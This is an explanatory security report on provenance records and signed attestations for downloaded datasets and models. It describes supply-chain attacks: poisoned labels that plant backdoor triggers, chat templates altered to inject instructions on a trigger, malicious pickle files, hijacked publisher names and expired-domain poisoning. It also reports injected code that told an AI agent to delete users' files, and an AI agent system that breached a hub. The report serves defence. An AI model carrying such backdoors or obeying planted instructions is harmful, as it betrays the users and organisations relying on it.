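# Licence and provenance attestation for third-party datasets and pretrained models

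## Third-party datasets and models, and what an attestation is

Organisations that build AI systems usually adapt datasets that others collected and models that others trained, often downloading them for free. An attestation is a signed statement about one of these datasets or models. It may record where the file came from, how it was made, what has been done to it since, or the terms on which others may use it. The main reason to ask for one is security, because an attacker who corrupts a popular dataset or model can compromise the systems built on it. Companies also want to know that they are legally allowed to use what they have downloaded.

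The thing an attestation describes is usually called an artefact. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), defines an artefact as a set of bits that software takes in or produces, which covers datasets, code packages and AI models.

A model consists of code, which lays down a sequence of calculations, and weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that go into those calculations. Training sets the weights. A program runs examples through the model, measures how far each output falls from the wanted answer, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. A pretrained model is one that somebody has already put through this process. Training a large model from nothing costs so much that developers frequently start from a pretrained one and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from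 their own task. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the case of a developer who takes a general image-recognition model and trains it on a much smaller set of medical scans until it can pick out abnormalities in X-rays. (They use "fine-tuning" narrowly, for updating the last few computations and freezing the rest. Many people use it for any further training of this sort.)

### The path from hub to deployment

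Developers share models and datasets through model hubs, which are websites that store them for download. The largest is Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,107,935 model repositories there, each a folder holding one model's files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the number had reached 3,273,389 by late November 2026. That is too many to read through by hand. Düzgün scanned them all and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. All five are in GGUF, a file format people use to run language models on their own computers, so the hub may hold more malicious models in other formats.

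Take a company that wants to sort customers' complaints by urgency. It downloads an open-weight language model (one whose maker has published the weights) and a public dataset of labelled complaints, fine-tunes the model on the dataset, and connects the result to the complaints form on its website. Google, in an April 2025 announcement of a tool for signing models, describes nearly the same route in three stages, foundation model, fine-tuning and application, and points out that different teams usually handle each stage and that they may work for different companies. By the time the complaints form goes live, people outside the company have had a say in what the files contain at seven points:

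1. Authors and website owners wrote the text from which the base model learned, and somebody else collected and filtered it.
2. The trainer, meaning the party that ran the training job, chose the training code and the mix of data, and perhaps hired people to rate the model's answers along the way.
3. Another party may have converted the weights to a different file format, or quantised them, which means storing each weight with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Either step produces a new file with a new maker.
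4. The publisher uploaded the files to the hub, together with any code the model needs. Chaudhuri and colleagues keep publisher and trainer apart, because the trainer may have no grounds for trusting the publisher.
5. The hub stored the files and delivered them, possibly through a mirror or a cache under someone else's control.
6. For the complaints dataset, one group gathered the records and another, often contract workers, attached the labels "urgent" and "not urgent".
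7. The authors of the loading library and the training framework wrote the code that turns all of this into a running model.

The company itself chooses the downloads, the settings of the fine-tuning run and the manner of deployment, and not much else.

According to Siddiq and colleagues, users trust the hub and its default settings, the hub relies on contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the hub to isolate and verify what they upload. They outline three ways an attacker could exploit this trust. The attacker could publish an altered copy of a good model as an improved version, or hijack a trusted maintainer's account. The attacker could also tamper with the files in transit or in a cache, so that the user loads an altered version even though the original repository is unchanged.

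### Poisoned data, backdoors and files that run code

Poisoning means changing training data or its labels so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries, warns that poisoned data can be hard to find because datasets are so large, especially when the data was poisoned at the source. The guidance also uses the term "model poisoning" for malicious changes to the model itself, but here "poisoning" refers only to data.

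A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose an attacker adds a few hundred records to the complaints dataset, each containing the same odd phrase and labelled "not urgent". After fine-tuning, the company's model may sort ordinary complaints correctly but mark any complaint containing that phrase as not urgent. A test on ordinary complaints would not reveal the backdoor. The backdoor could also have been in the base model before the company downloaded it.

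Both of these corrupt what the model does. Some files can also be used to attack the computer that opens them. Saving a model turns objects in memory into bytes on disk, which is called serialisation, and loading reverses it. Python's own format for this is pickle, and a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls that function with arguments supplied in the file. A legitimate file uses these instructions to rebuild arrays of weights, but an attacker can name a different function, such as one that runs operating system commands. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a file that holds one line of text plus an added instruction. When the user loads it, Python prints a taunt and then returns the text as usual. If the added instruction had silently copied passwords instead, the file would have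 appeared to load normally.

Safetensors, one safer format, stores weight values and no instructions for calling functions. Hugging Face released it in 2022, but adoption has been partial. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still held pickle files in March 2025. PyTorch, the main library for training models, now has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions. However, 219 of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories in the study contained a model that the loader would refuse. Some library authors switch the restriction off so that such models keep working.

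A repository with a safe weight format can still run code on the user's machine, because it may ship Python files beside the weights. New model designs sometimes need custom code that a configuration file can't replace. If the user sets an option to trust remote code, the loading library downloads that code and runs it with the user's privileges. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 (1.74%) of the Hugging Face repositories, including that of DeepSeek-R1, among the best-known open-weight models of 2025.

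Datasets can do the same. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), in July 2026 a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the hub's processing pipeline, one in a loader that ran code shipped with datasets and the other in how the pipeline handled a dataset's configuration. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent system, was able to run code on one of the hub's machines, collect credentials and move through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

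### Why models need records more than ordinary software does

A software buyer may be able to find out what a program does by having engineers reverse-engineer it, even without its source code. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that this is not possible with a model, because it has too many weights for anyone to work out from them what it will do, and testing covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. In the 2025 announcement, Google calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights".

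An engineer who suspects one function in a program can read its code to look for the fault, but nobody yet has a dependable way to inspect a large model for a backdoor. In practice the difference is smaller than this suggests, because hardly any company reads all the software it installs, and tests reveal a good deal about a model's ordinary behaviour.

The other checks that software teams rely on are also weaker for datasets and models. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that cleaning and copying may change a dataset's contents without changing its version number, that human review of a large dataset may be infeasible, and that training often involves improvised steps that nobody records in one place. For some software, a sceptic can recompile the source code and compare the result with the published file. Doing the same for a large model would mean paying for the training run again, and even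 then an exact match is hard to get.

So a record made at the time is often the best evidence available. The company can use it to investigate who made the weights, from what, and by which steps, though not to predict what the weights will do. If the company later learns that an attacker was inside a training platform, it can also use the records to identify which models came from that platform and so need examination and perhaps retraining.

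### Descriptions, provenance records, licence records and attestations

People use four terms for these documents interchangeably, though they mean different things. A description is a general account of the artefact for prospective users. For a model, this is usually a model card, which the publisher posts beside the files. A provenance record covers the artefact's origin, makers, inputs, processing, custody and later changes. A licence record covers the terms on which people may use the artefact and its inputs, with the evidence for those terms. An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact identified by its digest.

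A digest is a short value that a program computes from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a digest of 64 characters whatever the size of the file, and changing a single letter in the file changes the digest. A digital signature ties a digest to a signer, who holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software produces the signature from the private key and the digest, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that digest. If the file's digest still matches the signed one, the file has not changed since it was signed.

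Here is how a publisher might put each of the four for an imaginary dataset of complaints:

| Document | A sentence from it |
|---|---|
| Description | "The dataset holds 40,000 complaints to banks, in English, with labels for urgency, and suits the training of text classifiers." |
| Provenance record | "We copied the complaints from a regulator's website on 3 March 2026, a contractor labelled them in April, and on 6 May we removed 2,140 duplicates." |
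| Licence record | "We offer the dataset under the CC BY 4.0 licence, and the regulator's terms of use, of which we saved a copy on 3 March 2026, permit reuse with credit." |
| Attestation | "We declare, under our signature, that the provenance record above describes the file with this SHA-256 digest." |

Much of the confusion comes from treating model cards as provenance, because a good one describes the training data and states the licence. But anyone with permission to edit the repository can usually rewrite the card, and it may not identify the exact file it describes. Someone can also later replace the weights without updating the card.

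Lineage, another term that causes confusion, is the part of provenance that lists which artefacts were derived from which, and by what transformations. The complaints company would need it to learn that its base model was a quantised copy of somebody else's. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat provenance as the broader term because it also covers the infrastructure used and the signatures on inputs and outputs. An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models, software and other parts of a system. It overlaps with both lineage and provenance, but a bare list of parts leaves out how they were combined.

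An attestation can carry any of the other three documents. It adds a named signer and ties the document to one exact file, but it does not guarantee that the contents are true or the file is safe. Hugging Face warns its users that a signed upload establishes where a file came from, not whether it is harmful. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that digests and signatures check a dataset against its source, so they miss any change made before publication. A publisher could therefore sign the poisoned complaints dataset without knowing it was poisoned.

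The reliability of an attestation depends largely on whether the signer was in a position to know the facts. Someone who converted another party's model to a new format can vouch for the conversion, but can usually only repeat what the trainer said about the training run.

Three publications help an organisation decide when to ask for such statements and what to do with them. *ATLAS* (2020), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues attacks on AI systems, drawing on real incidents and realistic demonstrations. Its entry AML.T0010 covers attacks through the supply chain. SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues measures, called controls, that an organisation can adopt to protect security and privacy. Its control SR-4 deals with provenance. The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is Google's guidance on building AI systems securely,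 and the paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues is its instalment on the supply chain.

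## AI supply-chain compromise in MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic, the attacker's goal at a given stage, and by technique, how the attacker pursues that goal. AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) is a technique under the tactic Initial Access, the stage at which an attacker first gets into a system. MITRE defines the technique as gaining that access through the parts of the supply chain unique to AI, namely hardware, data and its annotations, AI software, and models.

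Sometimes the attacker needs a second kind of access to complete the attack. A backdoor in the complaints company's model is useful only to someone who can send it the trigger phrase. Anyone can do that through the public complaints form, but a model that sorts a company's internal documents would be harder to reach.

Each technique also has a maturity rating. "Feasible" means the attack has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means someone has carried it out in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. T0010 as a whole is rated Realized, though some of its sub-techniques are not.

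These details come from the July 2026 release of ATLAS. MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, has a copy of the entry, *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, which still had the same definition in late August 2026. MITRE revised parts of ATLAS almost every month in the first half of 2026, so citations of an entry should include the release.

### The six sub-techniques

T0010 has six sub-techniques. Four of them matter less for datasets and pretrained models:

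- Hardware (.000, Feasible) covers tampering with the chips and devices on which models run.
- AI Software (.001, Realized) covers the frameworks and tools used to build AI systems, as in December 2022, when an attacker uploaded a malicious package under the name of one that test versions of PyTorch needed, and the installer fetched it instead.
- Container Registry (.004, Demonstrated) covers overwriting a container image, a ready-to-run bundle of software that may include a model, in the store from which the victim deploys it.
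- AI Agent Tool (.005, Realized) covers the add-ons that let an AI agent send email, query a database or run code.

The Data sub-technique (.002) is Realized. Many projects train on large public datasets, so an attacker who corrupts one dataset can reach everyone who uses it. The corrupted data may change what a model learns. It may also carry ordinary malware, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

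Private datasets are also at risk, because companies often hire outside firms to label their data, and an attacker can change the labels during that work. The complaints company could gather every complaint itself and still train on corrupted labels. A provenance record that named only the source of the text would omit the labellers, who are best placed to corrupt the labels.

MITRE rates the publishing of poisoned training datasets as Demonstrated. Attackers have corrupted training data in real incidents, but the catalogue has no confirmed case in which they did so by publishing a poisoned dataset.

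The Model sub-technique (.003) is Realized as well. The victim is usually an organisation that fine-tunes a downloaded model, and the attacker can put malware in the model file or change how the model behaves. A separate technique, Manipulate AI Model (T0018), covers four ways to do this. Embedding malware is Realized, and the other three (changing the model's weights, its architecture, or the logic that builds its prompts) are Demonstrated.

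In this record, real attackers who tampered with models used malware rather than backdoors. The record may undercount backdoors, because a scanner can flag a model file that opens a network connection, while a backdoor in the weights could go unnoticed until someone triggers it.

MITRE added the attack on prompt logic in July 2026. The software that runs a language model puts a user's message into a template before passing it to the model. The template marks who is speaking and may add standing instructions. GGUF files contain this template alongside the weights. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe altered only the template, so that it gave the model extra instructions whenever a chosen trigger appeared. The attack worked on eighteen models from seven families, and in four of the programs used to run them. With the altered templates, the models leaked sensitive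 data and inserted the attacker's code into software they were writing. A user who compared the weights with the original's would have found no difference, so an attestation for a model needs to cover the template and configuration too.

### How T0010 differs from neighbouring entries

Several other ATLAS entries describe steps in the same attack and are easy to confuse with T0010. Suppose an attacker wants to corrupt the complaints company's model by way of its training data:

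1. The attacker uploads a doctored dataset to a hub. This is Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115).
2. The attacker gives it a name that makes it look like the work of a well-known university. This is Masquerading (T0074).
3. The company downloads the dataset and adds it to its training data. This is AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010), because the attacker has now got something into the company's system.
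4. The company trains on the dataset, and the doctored records change what the model does. This is Training Data Poisoning (T0020).

An attack may involve only some of these steps. Someone who breaks into the company's own training pipeline and edits the data uses T0020 with no third party involved. If nobody downloads the doctored dataset, the attack stops at T0115.

Masquerading also closely resembles Impersonation (T0073), but it disguises a file or its location, while Impersonation means posing as a trusted person or organisation to persuade somebody to do something.

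In an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109), the attacker publishes a legitimate dataset or model, waits for people to adopt it, and then releases a malicious update. MITRE explains that organisations tend to check a component most carefully when they first consider using it, so a later update may get past them. AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (T0111) covers attackers who first build up real downloads, stars and a history of honest projects, so a high download count is weak evidence that an artefact is safe.

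Older documents may cite T0019 for publishing poisoned datasets and T0058 for publishing poisoned models. The July 2026 release covers both techniques under T0115 and contains neither older number.

### Five kinds of compromise

The ATLAS entries are organised around the attacker's methods. To judge whether an attestation would help, it is more useful to ask who corrupted the artefact and when, because a signature can reveal only changes made after somebody signed. Sorted that way, there are five kinds of compromise:

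1. Alteration after publication: someone other than the publisher changes the artefact after its release, for example on a mirror.
2. Impersonation of a publisher: the attacker releases an artefact under a name that users take for one they trust.
3. Later replacement of an approved artefact: an organisation checks an artefact and approves it, and the publisher then puts a harmful version in its place.
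4. Corruption of an upstream source or of labels: the attacker tampers with the raw material, and an honest publisher builds the artefact from it.
5. A malicious publisher: the publisher knowingly releases a harmful artefact under its own name.

An attack can combine more than one of these.

The best-known case of alteration after publication concerns container registries. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 of them exposed on the internet, 70% of which let outsiders write to them, and 1,453 AI models that an attacker could have exploited. An attacker could have changed the model inside an image and put the image back under the same name, and an automated deployment system might then have installed it. Trend Micro says the case is based on a real attack, but MITRE classes it as an exercise, and its summary describes what an attacker could have done without naming a victim.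 The case is therefore good evidence that such an attack was possible, but much weaker evidence that one has happened.

PoisonGPT, from July 2023, is the classic demonstration of impersonation. Researchers at Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of the original's. The edited model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the change. GPT-J-6B is out of date, but someone could do the same with a current model.

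A month later, another researcher set up Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations. Employees of those organisations mistook the accounts for official ones and asked to join. The researcher then had full access to any models they uploaded and could have swapped them for malicious versions.

In 2025, researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could take over a publisher's exact name. Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name followed by the model's name. When an author deletes an account, someone else can register the account name and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that still requests the model by name will then receive the attacker's version.

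The same can happen to a model that has moved to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so old references keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If the original owner's account later no longer exists, an attacker who registers its name can recreate the old address and receive requests meant for the real model.

Unit 42 tried this attack on the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which offered models from Hugging Face. The replacement models contained code that gave the researchers control of the environment where the model ran. The researchers also found reusable names in open-source code, documentation and example notebooks, so the attack could reach people who had never visited Hugging Face. It counts as impersonation because a stranger is using a trusted name, although to a company that had already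 approved the original model it would look like a later replacement. A program that required a specific digest as well as a name would have rejected the new file.

The clearest case of later replacement involves an agent tool, not a model or dataset. In 2025 someone registered the name "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of software packages. The package let AI agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. The first versions were legitimate copies of Postmark's own tool. Once the package passed 1,000 downloads a week, its publisher released a version that sent the attacker a blind copy of every email. The publisher was an impostor from the start, but a company that inspected an early version would have found nothing wrong with the code. Companies that fetch the newest version of a model or dataset by name run the same risk.

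In a real incident that MITRE dates to 2020, someone corrupted an upstream data source. Antivirus companies get examples of malware from VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. The attacker took a sample of a common ransomware family, generated many variants with an automatic tool and uploaded them to the site. Most of the variants would not run, but several antivirus companies began to classify them as that ransomware. The files thus ended up, with misleading labels, in the data used to train detection models. Researchers have also shown that an attacker could poison large web datasets by buying expired domains that the datasets still point to.

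An attacker can also compromise a publisher's source code. In July 2025 an outsider used a GitHub access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to Amazon's Q Developer extension, an AI assistant for programmers. The code contained instructions for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon included it in a release four days later, and only a syntax error stopped the code from running. If Amazon had signed that release, the signature would have been valid.

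In February 2025, the software security company ReversingLabs reported that malicious publishers had uploaded models to Hugging Face that gave an attacker control of the user's computer when loaded. The files appeared to have been damaged on purpose so that the malicious code ran before loading failed. Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them because it needed to read a file to the end. Hugging Face removed the models and changed the scanner.

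### The mitigations that MITRE links to T0010

ATLAS also lists 37 mitigations and says which techniques each one addresses. MITRE links eleven of them to T0010 or its sub-techniques. Eight concern the checking or protection of datasets and models:

| Mitigation | Linked to | What an organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Bill of Materials (M0023) | T0010 as a whole | List all the artefacts and resources used to build the system |
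| Verify AI Artifacts (M0014) | T0010 as a whole, Data | Check the cryptographic checksum of every artefact |
| Code Signing (M0013) | AI Software, Model | Enforce signature checks, and sign bills of materials |
| Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (M0025) | Data | Record each dataset's source and every modification |
| AI Red Team (M0035) | T0010 as a whole, AI Software, Data, Model, AI Agent Tool | Try to bring in untrusted artefacts and see whether the checks catch them |
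| Sanitize Training Data (M0007) | Data | Find poisoned data and remove or repair it before training |
| Validate AI Model (M0008) | Model | Test for backdoor triggers, data leakage and other signs of tampering |
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005) | Data, Model | Limit who can reach stored models and training data |

The other three are less closely related: running several different models so that a flaw in one does less damage (M0006), keeping models in the cloud and off users' devices (M0017), and filtering a generative model's inputs and outputs (M0020).

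The Code Signing mitigation is the closest to an attestation requirement. It says developers should sign software and models, and also "cryptographically sign SBOM and AIBOM components that track model or data provenance". (An SBOM, or software bill of materials, is the equivalent of an AI BOM for ordinary software.) MITRE also recommends signing to protect models from tampering, which helps against alteration after publication but not against corruption upstream.

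Verify AI Artifacts is less clear because its main description specifies checksums, which are digests used to detect changes, while the notes linking it to T0010 specify signatures. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the checksum listed beside it, but would also need the publisher's private key to forge a signature.

MITRE links its dataset provenance mitigation to the Data sub-technique but not the Model one, and has no equivalent mitigation for model provenance. This is odd, because ATLAS elsewhere lists dataset provenance as a defence against poisoned models. An organisation that downloads a model has to piece together advice from the entries on bills of materials and code signing. Explicit advice to check where an acquired model came from appears only in the red-teaming entry.

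That entry dates from July 2026 and would test whether the paperwork is effective. Staff at the complaints company could submit a doctored dataset, with a false account of its origin, through the usual approval process and see whether anyone rejects it. If nobody does, the company knows that its provenance checks are not working, and it can practise removing the dataset from everything built on it.

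Sanitizing data and validating models involve examining the artefact itself, so they might catch corruption that occurred before signing. In its note on validation, ATLAS tells organisations to ensure that the models they acquire do not respond to backdoor triggers. No test can currently ensure that, so a clean result should raise a company's confidence only somewhat.

MITRE does not list Vulnerability Scanning (M0016) among the mitigations for T0010, even though M0016 directly addresses malicious pickle files. Its guidance includes using scanners that can handle files too damaged to load fully, like those in the ReversingLabs case. MITRE links M0016 instead to User Execution (T0011), which covers loading the file, and to T0115, where it advises hubs to scan uploads before listing them. A company that consults the mitigations for T0010 should therefore also read those for T0011.

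MITRE also links no mitigation directly to the Hardware or Container Registry sub-techniques, and none to Impersonation or the rug pull. For Masquerading, it recommends restricting which software libraries a system may load and tracking dataset provenance, on the grounds that a record of sources and changes can expose a dataset that falsely appears to come from a trusted source.

None of the mitigations mentions licences. ATLAS catalogues attacks, and using a dataset without permission creates a legal problem for the user but doesn't give an attacker access.

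## What a provenance record should contain

MITRE advises organisations to record each dataset's source and every modification, but does not specify which fields to include. A full provenance record is a step-by-step history of one exact file. For each step, it gives the inputs and output (by digest), the operation, the code and settings, the date, and the person or organisation responsible. It also covers the time between steps, when whoever held the file could have changed it.

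People often use "provenance" to mean only lineage, which can leave out custody. The imaginary dataset of bank complaints might have spent April 2026, while the contractor was labelling it, on a shared drive that eleven people could edit. Copying a file to a drive creates no new data, so a lineage diagram might omit that month. If somebody later finds flipped labels, the company needs the custody history to work out who could have flipped them. It also needs the lineage so that, if the regulator's website turns out to have served altered files, it can find everything built from them.

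The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard offers a simple way to record this as entities (such as files), activities (such as a labelling job) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). Each activity uses some entities and generates others. If the record identifies every entity by its digest, the steps form a chain, because the file leaving one step should have the same digest as the file entering the next. A mismatch means the file changed between steps. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on attacks through audio training data, proposes a defence on this principle, in which each pipeline stage signs its output before the next stage uses it.

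### Fields for a dataset

| Field | Question it answers | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | Which dataset is this, and which release? | Two teams use one name for different files |
| Digest | Does this record describe this exact file? | Somebody can swap the file and keep the record |
| Sources | Where did the raw material come from? | When a source proves corrupt, nobody knows which datasets drew on it |
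| Method and dates of collection | How and when did the collector get it? | Nobody can tell whether collection overlapped with an attack on the source |
| Labellers | Who attached the labels, and under what instructions? | One bad labeller's work contaminates the rest for good |
| Filters and transformations | What did the makers remove, add or rewrite? | Nobody can find the step that introduced an error |
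| Synthetic data | Which records did a model write, and which model? | Flaws in that model pass into the dataset unnoticed |
| Custody | Who could change the data between steps? | An insider's edit looks like part of the original |
| Known defects | What problems have the makers already found? | Users train on data that its own makers no longer trust |

The transformation entry should include record counts as well as a description. In the complaints dataset, removing duplicates reduced the number of records from 42,140 to 40,000. If the published file holds 40,300, somebody has added 300 records since. Chaudhuri and colleagues go further and recommend treating each transformed version as a separate dataset, with its own provenance document and a link to the original.

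A code beside each label that identifies the labeller is enough to find one person's work and have somebody else redo it, so the publisher does not need to name every labeller in public. For synthetic records, the entry should give the digest of the model that generated them. If the model runs behind an online service, the entry should instead give its version and the dates of use.

The known-defects field is the most likely to change after release. A publisher who discovers a flaw should add a dated note and leave the earlier text unchanged, so that a user who already approved the dataset can show what the record contained at the time.

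*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, has a shorter list for training data: sources with exact versions, points of origin, checksums, preprocessing, and statistics such as the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The coalition recommends provenance as a defence against unsuitable data, data that the trainer had no right to use, faulty cleaning and deliberate poisoning. For poisoning, it also recommends access controls and integrity checks. These matter because an attacker who can write to the dataset may also be able to write to its record.

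### Fields for a model

| Field | Question it answers | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Which weights did training start from? | Nobody can trace a backdoor from the base model to its descendants |
| Training and fine-tuning data | What did the model learn from, and in what proportions? | A warning about a dataset reaches nobody who trained on it |
| Code, framework and settings | Which software turned the data into weights? | A faulty framework version leaves no trail to the models it affected |
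| Trainer | Who ran the job, and on which platform? | After a break-in at the platform, nobody knows which models to recheck |
| Publisher | Who released these files? | Somebody who merely uploaded a copy passes for its maker |
| Checkpoints | Which saved states led to the final weights? | An insider can swap one in the middle of a run |
| Quantisation, conversion and merging | What has anyone done to the weights since training? | The file matches nothing that the trainer released |
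| Evaluations | Who tested which exact file, and how? | People quote the original's results for an altered copy |

The record should include the proportions in which the training datasets were mixed, and a digest of the settings file that contains them. Trainers usually draw more heavily on some sources than on others. The Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a mix with 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. An attacker who had planted text in the forums could raise that 5% to 20% by editing one line of the settings file, and every dataset would still match its digest.

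The training data section of the record should also list the people who rated the model's answers during training. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that a malicious rater could encourage wrong answers, and that provenance would help a trainer find the affected models afterwards.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training program saves at intervals, so that a crash does not waste the whole run. The coalition describes how an insider could alter the latest checkpoint and then force the program to restart from it. The trainer can detect the change by recording a digest of each checkpoint when it is saved and checking that the digest still matches before loading it. However, large models have huge checkpoints, so computing a digest for every one slows the run.

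The record for a quantised or converted model should give the digest of the original. The record for a merged model, which combines the weights of two or more models, should give the digest of each parent and the recipe for combining them. These steps take little compute compared with training, so if the record names the tool, its version and the settings, a user can often repeat a conversion and check whether the result has the same digest.

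Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model will not know most of what happened before the download. They should link to the original trainer's record, if there is one, and write "unknown" in the remaining fields, because an empty field could mean that nothing happened or that nobody looked.

### One address, one digest or a hash tree

In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues still considered it an open question at Google how precisely a provenance record should identify its data. The options ranged from recording a dataset's web address to encoding every example in a structure that can be used to check whether a particular one was in the training data.

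The usual structure for that is a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. Suppose the complaints dataset had only four records:

1. The publisher computes a digest of each complaint together with its label. Call the four digests A, B, C and D.
2. The publisher joins A to B and computes the digest of the pair, AB, then does the same with C and D to get CD.
3. The publisher joins AB to CD and computes one last digest, the root, and puts the root in the provenance record.

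Changing the label on the third complaint from "urgent" to "not urgent" changes C, CD and the root. The tree also allows a short proof that the third complaint was in the dataset, without revealing the other three. The publisher hands over the labelled complaint, D and AB. The checker computes C from the labelled complaint, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD. If the result equals the published root, the complaint was in the dataset.

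Doubling the dataset adds only one digest to the proof. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses hash trees in a scheme for valuing training data, gives the number of digests as log₂ *n* for *n* records. The proof needs at most 16 digests of 32 bytes each for 40,000 complaints, and at most 33 for five billion records.

| What the record holds | What a user can prove with it | Cost of keeping it |
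|---|---|---|
| A web address | Nothing about the contents, which may have changed since | A line of text |
| One digest for the whole dataset | That a complete copy is identical to the original, but not which record differs if it isn't | 32 bytes |
| A hash tree over every record | That a single record was in the dataset, and which records have changed | 32 bytes for the root, plus the record digests: 1.3 megabytes for 40,000 records, 160 gigabytes for five billion |

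The hash tree protects only the data included in its first set of digests, so a publisher who left out the labels would not detect a flipped label. *Poisoned Acoustics* combines each recording's identifier, its label and the digests of its files. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also includes the source, the licence and a digest of the preprocessing, so that a trainer can show where a record came from.

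Short records each need a secret random number added before the digest is computed. Without it, anyone who can guess the wording of a complaint can compute its digest and look for it in the list, which might expose a customer.

A hash tree does not prove that a trainer used the dataset. A dishonest trainer could publish the root of a clean dataset and train on another. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* notes that its own scheme likewise protects the integrity of the records but does not prove that the training was done correctly. Proving that a record was absent is also much harder than proving that it was present, unless the publisher sorts the records before building the tree or discloses all the digests.

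For a dataset the size of the complaints file, a tree takes so few resources that the publisher may as well keep one. For a dataset with billions of records, one digest per file is a reasonable compromise, since publishers already split datasets of that size into many files.

### Datasets that are lists of links

Publishers of many large image datasets release only a list of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the images separately. They do this because storage is expensive and copyright or privacy law may stop them from handing out copies. Whoever controls one of the addresses can therefore change the dataset without changing the list.

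Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated what it would cost an attacker to control part of a dataset by buying domain names that their owners had let lapse. In 2022 they looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the lapsed ones were for sale. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images, or roughly 40,000. Older lists were more vulnerable, but even a new one was at risk. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because collecting them had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed.

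The researchers named this attack split-view poisoning, since the publisher and the user see different things at the same address. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, they bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one internet address asked for at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset, and if at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. More than 800 downloads in six months met both conditions. (The servers answered every request with "not found", so nobody received poisoned data.)

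They then tested the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose images whose captions suited the attack and whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 of them, or 0.00025% of the dataset. A model trained on the altered dataset misclassified the target image in 60% of trials. Attacks meant to make an image generator's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable succeeded more than 90% of the time.

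The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already used this attack. They found none in LAION-400M. In Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 list of 3.3 million images, one domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only serving advertisements. There is strong evidence that the attack was cheap and effective in 2023, but there was no evidence that anyone had used it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, still describes attacks of this sort as "increasingly practical".

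A digest for each image stops split-view poisoning. The publisher computes the digest from the image as first collected and lists it beside the image's URL. The user's download program computes the digest of each file it receives and discards any file that doesn't match, including any image that a domain's new owner has substituted.

This defence depends on the digest covering the image itself and on the download program checking it. LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, came with digests of the address and caption only. Two of the older datasets included image digests, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one had code to verify them. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets added image digests, and the researchers wrote a checking option for the most popular download program.

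Requiring images to match their recorded digests makes a dataset much smaller. Carlini and colleagues compared the original images from Conceptual Captions 3M with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million, a third of the dataset, matched their digests. Websites had resized, re-encoded or otherwise altered the other 1.8 million, and almost all of those changes were presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep many of these images. But it would also make the dataset vulnerable to attack again, because people have learned to make images that fool such hashes.

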